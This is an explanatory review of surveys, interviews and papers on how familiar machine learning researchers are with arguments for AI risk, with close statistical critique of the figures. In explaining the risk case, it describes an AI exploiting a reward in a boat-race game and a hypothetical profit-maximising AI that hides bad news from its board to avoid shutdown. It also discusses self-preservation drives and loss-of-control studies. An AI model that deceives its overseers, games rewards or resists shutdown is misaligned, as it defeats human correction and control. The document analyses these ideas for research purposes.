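# How familiar machine learning researchers are with AI risk arguments: surveys, interviews and programme records

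## The risk arguments and what it means to be familiar with them

Since 2016 several groups have asked machine learning researchers, who build the systems most people now call AI, whether they know the argument that advanced AI could escape human control, and what they think of it. "Advanced AI" means AI able to do most or all human cognitive work. The groups' evidence comes from questionnaires, long conversations, and records of the researchers who took their courses. The argument has many versions, but the core risk case is roughly that people may build highly capable AI, which may pursue goals its designers did not intend and may resist correction, with catastrophic results.

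How familiar researchers appear to be with AI risk arguments depends heavily on what they are asked. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, and the summary on the *Interviews* website reports that 76% had heard of "AI safety" and 41% had heard of "AI alignment". These figures don't measure how many could have explained why anyone is worried about AI.

### The core risk case

In *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, a talk for computer scientists at Stanford, Gates (2022) explained the case for AI risk step by step to listeners new to it. The argument starts with AI's growing capability. Engineers used to build a separate AI system for each task, such as translating text or predicting how proteins fold. By 2022 a single DeepMind model, Gato, could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Models also kept improving as developers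 added computing power and data. The talk took place five months before ChatGPT's release, when this step needed more defending than it does now.

The next argument concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Gates illustrated this with a boat-racing game, Coast Runners. The designers wanted the AI to win races but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in one corner of the course collecting bonus items because that earned more points than racing.

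A badly chosen reward can cause trouble, but an AI can also learn the wrong lesson from a good one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Mistakes like these aren't catastrophic in ordinary software, because someone can notice the circling boat, switch it off and fix the reward. But an AI that can plan ahead and work out that people might switch it off has a reason to stop them, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Gates quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If this is right, developers may get only one attempt with a sufficiently capable system, since a version with slightly wrong goals would resist being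 fixed.

Another question is whether such a system could get its way. Software can copy itself, earn money online, buy more computing power and improve its own code, and Gates argued that a system at least as good at reasoning as people could find ways to kill them, for instance with an engineered pandemic. It would not need to hate people to do this, just as people tread on ants without ill will because the ants are in the way.

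Alignment and control are separate conditions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that good enough safeguards might also control a misaligned one. The core risk argument needs both alignment and control to fail, so someone can accept everything about the boat race and still expect the safeguards to hold.

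### Instrumental convergence

The argument depends mostly on the claim about shutdown. That claim is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, is an early statement of an AI risk argument. Omohundro listed several "drives", or tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A short spoken version, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it will act to stay on. More computing power would help it play, so it will try to get more.

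Omohundro's reason for expecting such single-mindedness came from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every leg, and never end up better off. An agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove its inconsistencies, so Omohundro expected advanced systems to end up close to this ideal, whatever design they started from.

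*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave instrumental convergence its present name and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain aims because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, whereas most people have a good reason to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do so.

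Both writers allowed exceptions. Bostrom noted that an agent among rivals of similar power may find nothing left to acquire. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

An AI can have a reason to avoid being shut down even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose a company's board puts an AI in charge and tells it to maximise profit. The AI expects the company to earn $100 million if it stays in charge and $60 million if the board shuts it down and replaces it. It has bad news to report, and a full report would carry a 10% chance of a shutdown. The expected profit from a full report is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60, or $96 million. A one-page memo that leaves out the bad news removes that risk and raises the expected profit to $100 million, so the AI would send the memo.

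Suppose the goal also counts misleading the board as a loss of $10 million. The memo is then worth $90 million, which is less than the full report. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 50%, the full report is worth only $80 million, and the memo is again the better option. Much of the disagreement about instrumental convergence is about whether developers can put the right things into the goal and give them enough weight to prevail when the stakes rise.

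### Weighing the argument

Thorstad works from a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
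5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A person can reject any of these premises. Thorstad himself challenges instrumental convergence, which supporters use to defend the premises about alignment and power-seeking. He thinks Bostrom's formulation conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that many agents will actually pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The core risk case depends on an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that the leading arguments, including the mathematical ones, don't establish this.

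*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, as with the company AI that counts deception as a drawback. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much it predicts, because without knowing an agent's goals one can't always rank its options by how much power they bring. But he thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents the core risk case is about.

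Experiments have not settled how plausible loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged it "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The label describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The evidence was weak mainly because the test settings were artificial, so the results may not carry over to real use. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its evidence was already old when it appeared in October 2026.

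### Five levels of familiarity

"Familiar with the argument" can mean at least five things:

1. Having heard of "AI safety". Many people use the phrase for work on the faults of today's systems, so a yes may have nothing to do with the core risk case.
2. Having heard of "alignment". This is closer to the subject, but it is still only a word.
3. Knowing a technical term such as "instrumental convergence", which people mostly meet in writing about AI risk.
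4. Being able to state the argument, including why an AI with a harmless goal might resist shutdown.
5. Having weighed it, which means knowing which premises one doubts, and why, and what the other side would answer.

Tick-box questions can record the first three. Finding out whether someone can state the argument takes an open question or a conversation, and finding out whether they have weighed it probably takes a long conversation.

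People don't always reach these levels of familiarity in order. Gates remarked that researchers who had heard of alignment "wouldn't necessarily be able to define it", so they may know the term without knowing the argument. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew knew the argument without the term. He easily followed the point about the chess robot and explained it to his friends. Adults in Omohundro's audiences sometimes did worse. A few stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. They had heard the argument, but it's harder to say whether they had weighed it.

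The same gap may appear in Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least about 14% of the experts accepted the conclusion without really knowing the term. However, agreeing with a survey statement is weak evidence of knowing the reasoning behind it, and some of these experts may have been thinking of films.

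Being familiar with the argument is also different from accepting it. Thorstad can state it in detail and remains unconvinced, while someone else may tick "agree" after thinking about it for ten seconds.

### Reading the numbers

A sampling frame is the list from which a study draws its participants. In these studies it is usually people with papers at large machine learning conferences, above all NeurIPS and ICML. For *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 people at random from submissions to the 2021 conferences and added the other five on recommendation. An engineer who trains models at a company and never publishes isn't on the list, so a figure for conference authors may be quite wrong for such engineers.

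The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Field emailed 1,090 people and counted 111 responses, about 10%. A low rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't in a way relevant to the question, which is one form of selection effect.

Suppose 400 out of 1,000 researchers know the core risk case, and they are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about AI risk (15% against 7.5%). Then 60 people who know the case and 45 who don't would reply. The response rate would be an unremarkable 10.5%, but measured familiarity would be 57%, when the true figure is 40%. Gates didn't mention risk in the first email to interviewees for this sort of reason. That helps avoid over-representing people who are already worried, but the sample can still miss people who are too busy to talk.

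Most figures on familiarity are also self-reported. Field's five-point scale runs from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well", with no test of what respondents know. Some people will overstate their knowledge to avoid looking ignorant, and a careful expert may understate it. Two people who know the same amount may also choose different answers, such as "know a little" and "know a fair amount".

The margin of error measures only how far the percentage in a random sample is likely to lie from the percentage in the whole frame. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Of the 96 people who gave a usable answer, 41% had heard of alignment, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59/96) = 0.098, or about 10 points either way. The share among all the authors in the frame could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 51%.

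The formula does not account for selection effects. In the invented survey, it gives a range of roughly 48% to 67%, which excludes the true figure of 40%.

Small groups have much wider margins of error. In a subfield with 15 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of about 25 percentage points, so ranking such small subfields by familiarity means very little. Halving a margin requires four times as many respondents. A comparison between two surveys is subject to the uncertainty in both. With about 100 respondents in each, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

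## Surveys that ask researchers how familiar they are

Two surveys have asked machine learning researchers to rate their own familiarity with AI safety, but they asked about very different things. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 3% of conference authors were "not familiar at all" with AI safety research in 2019. Several years later, Field found that 63% of AI experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Most of the gap between these results disappears when the questions are more alike.

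### A broad definition of AI safety

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Some had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences. Others had papers at the 2015 conferences and had taken part in a similar survey in 2016. A lottery gave one in ten respondents a $250 gift card, and the median respondent took about 17 minutes.

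Respondents first read a definition of AI safety research as work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. Its examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to adversarial inputs or to data unlike their training data, and making sure that a system's behaviour matches the operator's true intentions. Respondents then rated their familiarity on a slider from 0 to 4, where 0 meant that they might be hearing of the concept for the first time and 4 meant, for instance, that they had worked on it.

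| Familiarity with AI safety research | Respondents | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not familiar at all) | 8 | 3% | 1 point |
| 1 | 71 | 25% | 3 points |
| 2 | 90 | 32% | 3 points |
| 3 | 72 | 25% | 3 points |
| 4 (very familiar) | 42 | 15% | 2 points |

The true share of "very familiar" authors could plausibly be from 11% to 19%, leaving aside selection effects. The average rating was about 2.2, slightly above the middle of the scale.

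These results come from 283 of the 524 respondents, and one more left the slider blank. The 283 are about 9% of everyone Zhang and colleagues invited, although some of the others may never have seen the question.

The definition is so broad that a high rating is weak evidence that a researcher knows the core risk case. Someone who has spent five years on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, has worked on one of the listed topics. They could honestly choose 4 without ever having come across the idea that an AI might resist being switched off. The example about the operator's true intentions describes the alignment problem, but the definition doesn't include catastrophe or resistance to correction.

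An earlier definition of AI safety, used in the 2016 survey, listed research on long-term existential risks among its examples. Zhang and colleagues changed the definition after consulting AI safety researchers, and the new examples leave out existential risk.

Many respondents may have known the core risk case well in 2019, but none of the survey's published questions tested this. Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems with AI. One was making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". The largest accident on the list was a critical system failure, such as a power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash.

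### Differences between groups of researchers

Familiarity varied little between the groups that Zhang and colleagues compared. Academics averaged 2.22 on the five-point scale (standard error 0.07), about the same as people in industry, who averaged 2.31 (0.11). By region of first degree, the averages were 2.45 for North America (0.14), 2.16 for Asia (0.11) and 2.12 for Europe (0.12).

The largest difference was between people who took their first degree in the United States, who averaged 2.48 (0.15), and those who took it in China, who averaged 1.98 (0.17). The gap of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.44 either way, so it is probably real but could be very small. The two averages also come from only 56 and 42 people, respectively, and anyone who compares enough pairs of groups will eventually find a gap like this by chance.

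The survey somewhat over-represents junior academics. Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on 446 people who had not responded. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be PhD students (33% against 20%) and to work in academia (80% against 68%). Their average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it, was lower (14 against 20). Zhang and colleagues did not consider this level of bias worrying, and they noted that their response rate was higher than in the comparable surveys they had reviewed.

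Public records can't show whether people interested in safety were more willing to respond. Any such selection effect was probably smaller than in a survey only about AI risk, because much of the 2019 questionnaire covered other topics, including forecasts of AI progress, immigration and military research.

### Familiarity and support for safety research

Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety were slightly more likely to want it prioritised. Zhang and colleagues asked how much priority AI safety research should get compared with the present, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more), and 68% wanted more. Each extra point of familiarity was associated with a 0.10-point higher answer (standard error 0.049).

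The difference between the two ends of the familiarity scale is small. The model predicts an answer of 0.71 for someone who has never heard of AI safety and 1.11 for someone who has worked on it. Both round to 1, which stands for "more", so both people would probably tick the same box. The correlation is about 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The link shrank to 0.086 (standard error 0.047) when Zhang and colleagues controlled for gender, place of study, place of work and type of employer. They do not mark either figure as statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the model with these controls, being a man was associated with an answer 0.48 points lower, a bigger difference than between the two ends of the familiarity scale.

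Familiarity with AI safety was more clearly linked to support for pre-publication review, in which researchers seriously discuss the ethics of risky work before publishing it. This result survived the correction, but the practice would appeal as much to someone worried about surveillance or fake news as to someone worried about losing control of AI.

### Eight technical terms

Field instead asked 111 respondents about vocabulary. They were not a random sample of conference authors. Most people on the mailing list had papers at NeurIPS, and Field added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a research programme on AI safety and governance. Field was also a fellow there, and ERA's *Our Fellows* page lists "AI Safety Perceptions Among Experts" as Field's project.

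Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms, four from literature reviews of AI safety and four from machine learning courses at Stanford. Field chose each set to range from widely known to highly specialised terms. The possible answers were "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". The table gives the share of respondents who chose either of the first two.

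| Term | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue what people intend | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals seeking the same means | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
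| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how neighbouring variables depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

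Two thirds of the experts knew at least a little about the alignment problem, and 47% knew it well or fairly well. Fewer were that familiar with scalable oversight (23%), instrumental convergence (21%) or coherent extrapolated volition (8%), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

The academics did worse than the whole sample on the three more specialised safety terms, as expected, since the whole sample includes people who work on AI safety. But they did slightly better on the alignment problem, by three percentage points. If the figures are right, some respondents outside both academia and safety research must have known it rather badly, though a handful of people could produce a difference that small.

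Field also found that safety researchers knew the machine learning terms slightly less well than the other respondents, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields. The survey results therefore partly reflect specialists knowing the vocabulary of their own speciality.

### What the 21% figure means

The detailed results of Field's survey show that 21% of experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract misreports the first figure, the survey's best-known number, by stating that "only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of" the term.

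So at least 37% of the experts had heard of the term. The true figure could be higher, because Field's table combines "Heard of it" and "Never heard of it" into a single 63%. If a third of that 63% had heard of the term, for example, the total would be 58%, nearly three times the figure in the abstract.

The paper's discussion repeats the mistake and also makes it about coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8% as the share who had heard of it, although the table implies at least 23%.

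The corrected result still shows that most of these experts did not know the term in any useful sense. With 111 respondents, the 63% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so even the low end is above half. At most 63% of respondents had never come across the term, and the share was that high only if nobody chose "Heard of it", so the survey doesn't support the claim that four in five experts had never come across it.

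### Why the two surveys give such different results

Researchers are more likely to say they are familiar with AI safety when a survey defines it broadly. Nearly everyone in machine learning has some contact with robustness or interpretability, and someone who has just read that these count as AI safety is unlikely to say they have never heard of it. Respondents are more likely to say no when asked about a technical term, because they either recognise it or don't. The question as Field prints it lists only the terms, with no definition to help respondents recognise them.

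Both scales have five points, so one can compare them by grouping the two lowest answers on each scale and doing the same with the two highest.

| Survey and subject | Two lowest answers | Middle answer | Two highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: AI safety research | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Field: AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Field: scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
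| Field: instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Field: coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

As the first two rows show, when Field asked about something widely known, the answers were quite similar to those of 2019. The comparison is rough, because Field labelled every answer whereas Zhang and colleagues described only the ends of their slider, and a "1" on that slider may not mean the same as "Heard of it". The large differences are between terms within Field's own survey.

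The different dates and samples don't explain why the figures for specialised terms are so low. Field's respondents answered after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic, and some of them worked on AI safety, both of which should have raised familiarity. In Gates's 2022 interviews, far more interviewees had heard of "AI safety" than of "AI alignment", which shows how much wording can matter even within one group.

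Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In response to Field's machine learning questions, about 43% of the experts said they had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation. This is the textbook name for adjusting a model until its average error on the training data is as low as possible, which most of them have surely done. Similarly, a researcher may have thought about why a chess robot would avoid being switched off without knowing that philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

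This may partly explain why 51% of Field's respondents expected drives towards self-preservation and control in advanced AI, although most did not know the term. But agreeing with that statement is an imperfect test of knowing the idea. The statement is that such drives will "spontaneously emerge", whereas in Bostrom's account an agent reasons its way to self-preservation. Someone who understood Bostrom's account well might therefore disagree with the statement.

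The optional written answers reveal a bit more about what respondents knew than their ticked boxes could. Field asked what people considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent wrote "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", which suggests some familiarity with the shutdown argument. Another named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. That isn't the main argument for AI risk, so it's hard to tell whether this respondent had ever encountered the main one.

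Neither survey checked whether respondents overstated their familiarity. One way to check is to include an invented term in the list and count how many respondents say they know it. All eight of Field's terms are real, and Zhang and colleagues asked about only one subject.

### Tools and agents

Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. People who thought future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Field called this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. People with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

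Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more with the statement about turning AIs off than those who thought nobody should ever build AGI, averaging 3.4 out of 5 compared with 1.8. Field defined AGI here as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

The description of the two views is useful, but it's less clear that experts divide into two camps. Field drew a network of statements, linking two when responses to them had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. Experts spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with many in the middle, would produce the same network. Field also chose the statements with the strongest correlations for the network, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would in the full set of answers.

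The average answers could mean that about half the experts agreed and half disagreed, or that most were near the middle and a few had strong opinions. On whether future AIs will be tools, for example, the average was 3.06 with a standard deviation of 1.07, where 3 is neutral.

Some widely shared beliefs also cut across the two views. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. This position is coherent, and it doesn't fit neatly into either view.

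### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

The survey gives little support to Field's suggestion that scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". The suggestion is plausible, and if it is right, many sceptics would change their minds once they had read the arguments.

The main evidence is a set of correlations. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring this gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

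The correlation is also imprecise. With roughly 86 respondents (an inference explained below), it could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.02 to −0.42. Four safety terms and nine statements also make 36 possible pairs. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, about two of these would pass by chance even if familiarity were unrelated to any of the beliefs.

Field reports that 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, against 41% of the rest. The difference may well be large, but the estimate is imprecise because the first group probably had only about 20 people, three of whom agreed. The 26-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

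The equivalent comparison for instrumental convergence is weaker. Of the people who knew the term, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap this large in groups of that size.

#### How few people the group comparisons rest on

Safety researchers in the survey gave very different answers from everyone else. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, where 1 means strong disagreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On the statement that we can always turn AIs off, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71.

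Field does not give the number of people behind each average, but the averages suggest it. An average of whole-number answers from seven people must be a multiple of one seventh, and all nine of the safety researchers' averages are (1.57 is 11/7, and 1.29 is 9/7), so there were probably seven of them. The industry averages all fit 14 people and the academic ones 55. The percentages for respondents' occupations suggest similar group sizes. Field reports 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others, which fits 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, but not any whole numbers out of 111. Field also says that only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

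If this inference is right, a single safety researcher who switched from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the group's average by 0.57. That is smaller than the largest gaps between safety researchers and the others, but larger than the gap on self-preservation drives, where safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35.

That last gap concerns the statement closest to instrumental convergence. Most academics had not learned the term and safety researchers presumably had, yet the two groups differed less on this statement than on almost any other. If academics were sceptical because they didn't know the argument, one would expect a larger gap here. With only seven safety researchers, though, this is weak evidence.

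#### How seven people could produce the correlation

The seven safety researchers also affect the correlation. Suppose they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, while the 69 academics and industry staff averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 1.1 within each group. The safety researchers averaged about 1.8 points lower than everyone else in Field's data on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. These figures would produce a correlation of about −0.23 across the whole sample, even if knowing the term made no difference to the opinions of the other 69 people.

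The familiarity averages in this example are invented, so the example doesn't prove that the real correlation arose this way. But it shows that the correlation could exist simply because the sample contains a few people who work in AI safety. They know the vocabulary and are worried, and most came through one fellowship. Repeating the calculation without them would be an easy check.

Even a correlation among the remaining respondents would not show that ignorance causes scepticism. Opinions can also affect familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and learn terms such as "scalable oversight", while people who think the subject is silly have little reason to. Friends, employers and online communities can also influence both, by teaching people the terms and making them worried.

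Field's other argument is that most experts already take catastrophic risks seriously, so they can't fundamentally reject the premises. This finding supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. 77% thought that researchers should be concerned and 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 40% were in both groups, again assuming that the same people answered both questions. Evidently many people can be concerned about catastrophic risks without knowing the term. Some of them may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as autonomous weapons or the collapse of public trust.

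To find out whether learning the arguments changes researchers' minds, a study would have to give the arguments to some researchers and not others, or follow the same researchers for several years. Field included a short reading experiment in which opinions barely changed, but a five-minute passage doesn't give a newcomer knowledge of the literature.

#### Asking about the argument itself

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a better question about familiarity, though not of machine learning researchers. They surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how much people already knew of the case that AI more capable than humans might threaten humanity's existence. This wording avoids both of the earlier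 problems because it refers to the right subject and doesn't require anyone to know a technical term.

Of the 89 people who completed the surveys before and after the event, 11% described themselves as experts, 36% said they had heard or read a great deal about the arguments, 35% a moderate amount and 17% a little. One person had heard nothing. Before the talk, the people who knew more were not significantly more worried than those who knew less. If unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, one would expect a clear link between knowledge and worry.

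These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Someone who knew little about AI risk and wasn't worried would probably have stayed at home, and the absence of such people could hide a link between familiarity and concern that exists among people in general. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any field.

The changes in people's estimates during the event fit Field's idea better. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Hearing the case seemed to raise newcomers' estimates, at least for an hour, although there was no comparison group and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. By the end of the evening, people who were more familiar tended to be less worried (a correlation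 of −0.25).

Kestin and Soares asked about previous exposure only after the event, which is a small weakness. Someone who has just heard an hour of detailed argument may answer "a little" when they would have claimed more beforehand.

People who know the arguments thoroughly also disagree with each other. Thorstad, for example, is a sceptic who knows the literature well, and some people who work on AI safety are sceptics too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

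## A statement of the argument put to conference authors from 2016 on

One way to avoid the problem of vocabulary is to show researchers the argument and ask what they think of it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has led four waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which does this. Results are available for the first three. In each, some respondents read a short statement by Stuart Russell of why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. In 2023, 86% of these readers said the problem it described was at least moderately important, compared with about two thirds in 2016.

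Nobody asked the conference authors whether they had come across the argument before, so their answers show what they thought of it when it was presented to them, not how many already knew it.

### Who took part

| Wave | Dates | Authors on the list | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | NeurIPS and ICML 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | Half of NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
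| 2023 | 11 to 24 October | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sent the first wave to everyone with a paper at either conference (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The second wave went to a random half of the authors because another survey was using the other half (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The second wave closed almost four months before ChatGPT's release.

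Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe both later waves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and offered everyone $50. About 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider range of venues probably explains little of any change since 2022.

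Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,322 people rated the importance of Russell's problem and 1,329 said how much priority AI safety research should get. Those add up to 2,651, almost exactly the number who finished the survey (2,650), so each respondent apparently got one question or the other. People who saw a question nearly always answered it (96% on average in 2023), so the small numbers don't mean that most people skipped the questions about risk, as some readers have thought. A random half of the respondents also represents all of them well.

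### What the statement says

Russell is concerned about machines that are very good at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". By good decisions he means choosing actions that score highly on whatever objective the machine has. He gives two reasons for worry. The first is that the objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because these help it carry out its task.

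The statement ends with a point about optimisation. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those other variables.

In an invented example, a factory has a budget of 10 to divide between output, x, and safety, y. The owner cares about both and values the result at x × y, so the best division for her is 5 and 5, which is worth 25. An AI instructed to maximise x spends all 10 on output. This doubles x, but the result is worth 0 to the owner. The AI neglects safety only because money spent on it can't go towards output. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

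The statement contains most of the core risk case. The first reason it gives is the alignment problem, and the second is instrumental convergence, though it doesn't use that term. But it describes the outcome only as "highly undesirable", with no mention of extinction or a takeover, and it leaves readers to infer that a system that wants to stay in existence might resist correction.

Respondents then said whether they thought the argument pointed to an important problem. They also compared the problem with others in AI, judging how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

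### How researchers answered

AI Impacts gives the full distributions for 2022 and 2023, the latter in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Does the argument point to an important problem? | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 37% | 41% |
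| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |

| Compared with other problems in AI | Much less | Less | About as much | More | Much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of working on it today, 2022 | 10% | 30% | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| Value of working on it today, 2023 | 8% | 22% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
| Difficulty, 2022 | 5% | 9% | 29% | 31% | 26% |
| Difficulty, 2023 | 3% | 10% | 30% | 36% | 21% |

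The 2023 figures come from 1,322 people for importance, 1,321 for value and 1,274 for difficulty. The 2022 figures probably come from about 270 people. That year, 536 people finished the survey and 263 of them answered the question on priorities, which would leave roughly 273 for Russell's statement if the two questions again went to different halves of the respondents.

For the first wave, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that two thirds of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, and that a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in the field.

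#### How much changed before ChatGPT

Most of the change came before ChatGPT was released. The share of respondents who thought the problem at least moderately important rose from about 67% in 2016 to 82% in the summer of 2022 and 86% in October 2023. Given the sample sizes, the first rise is probably real, but the second is within the margin of error.

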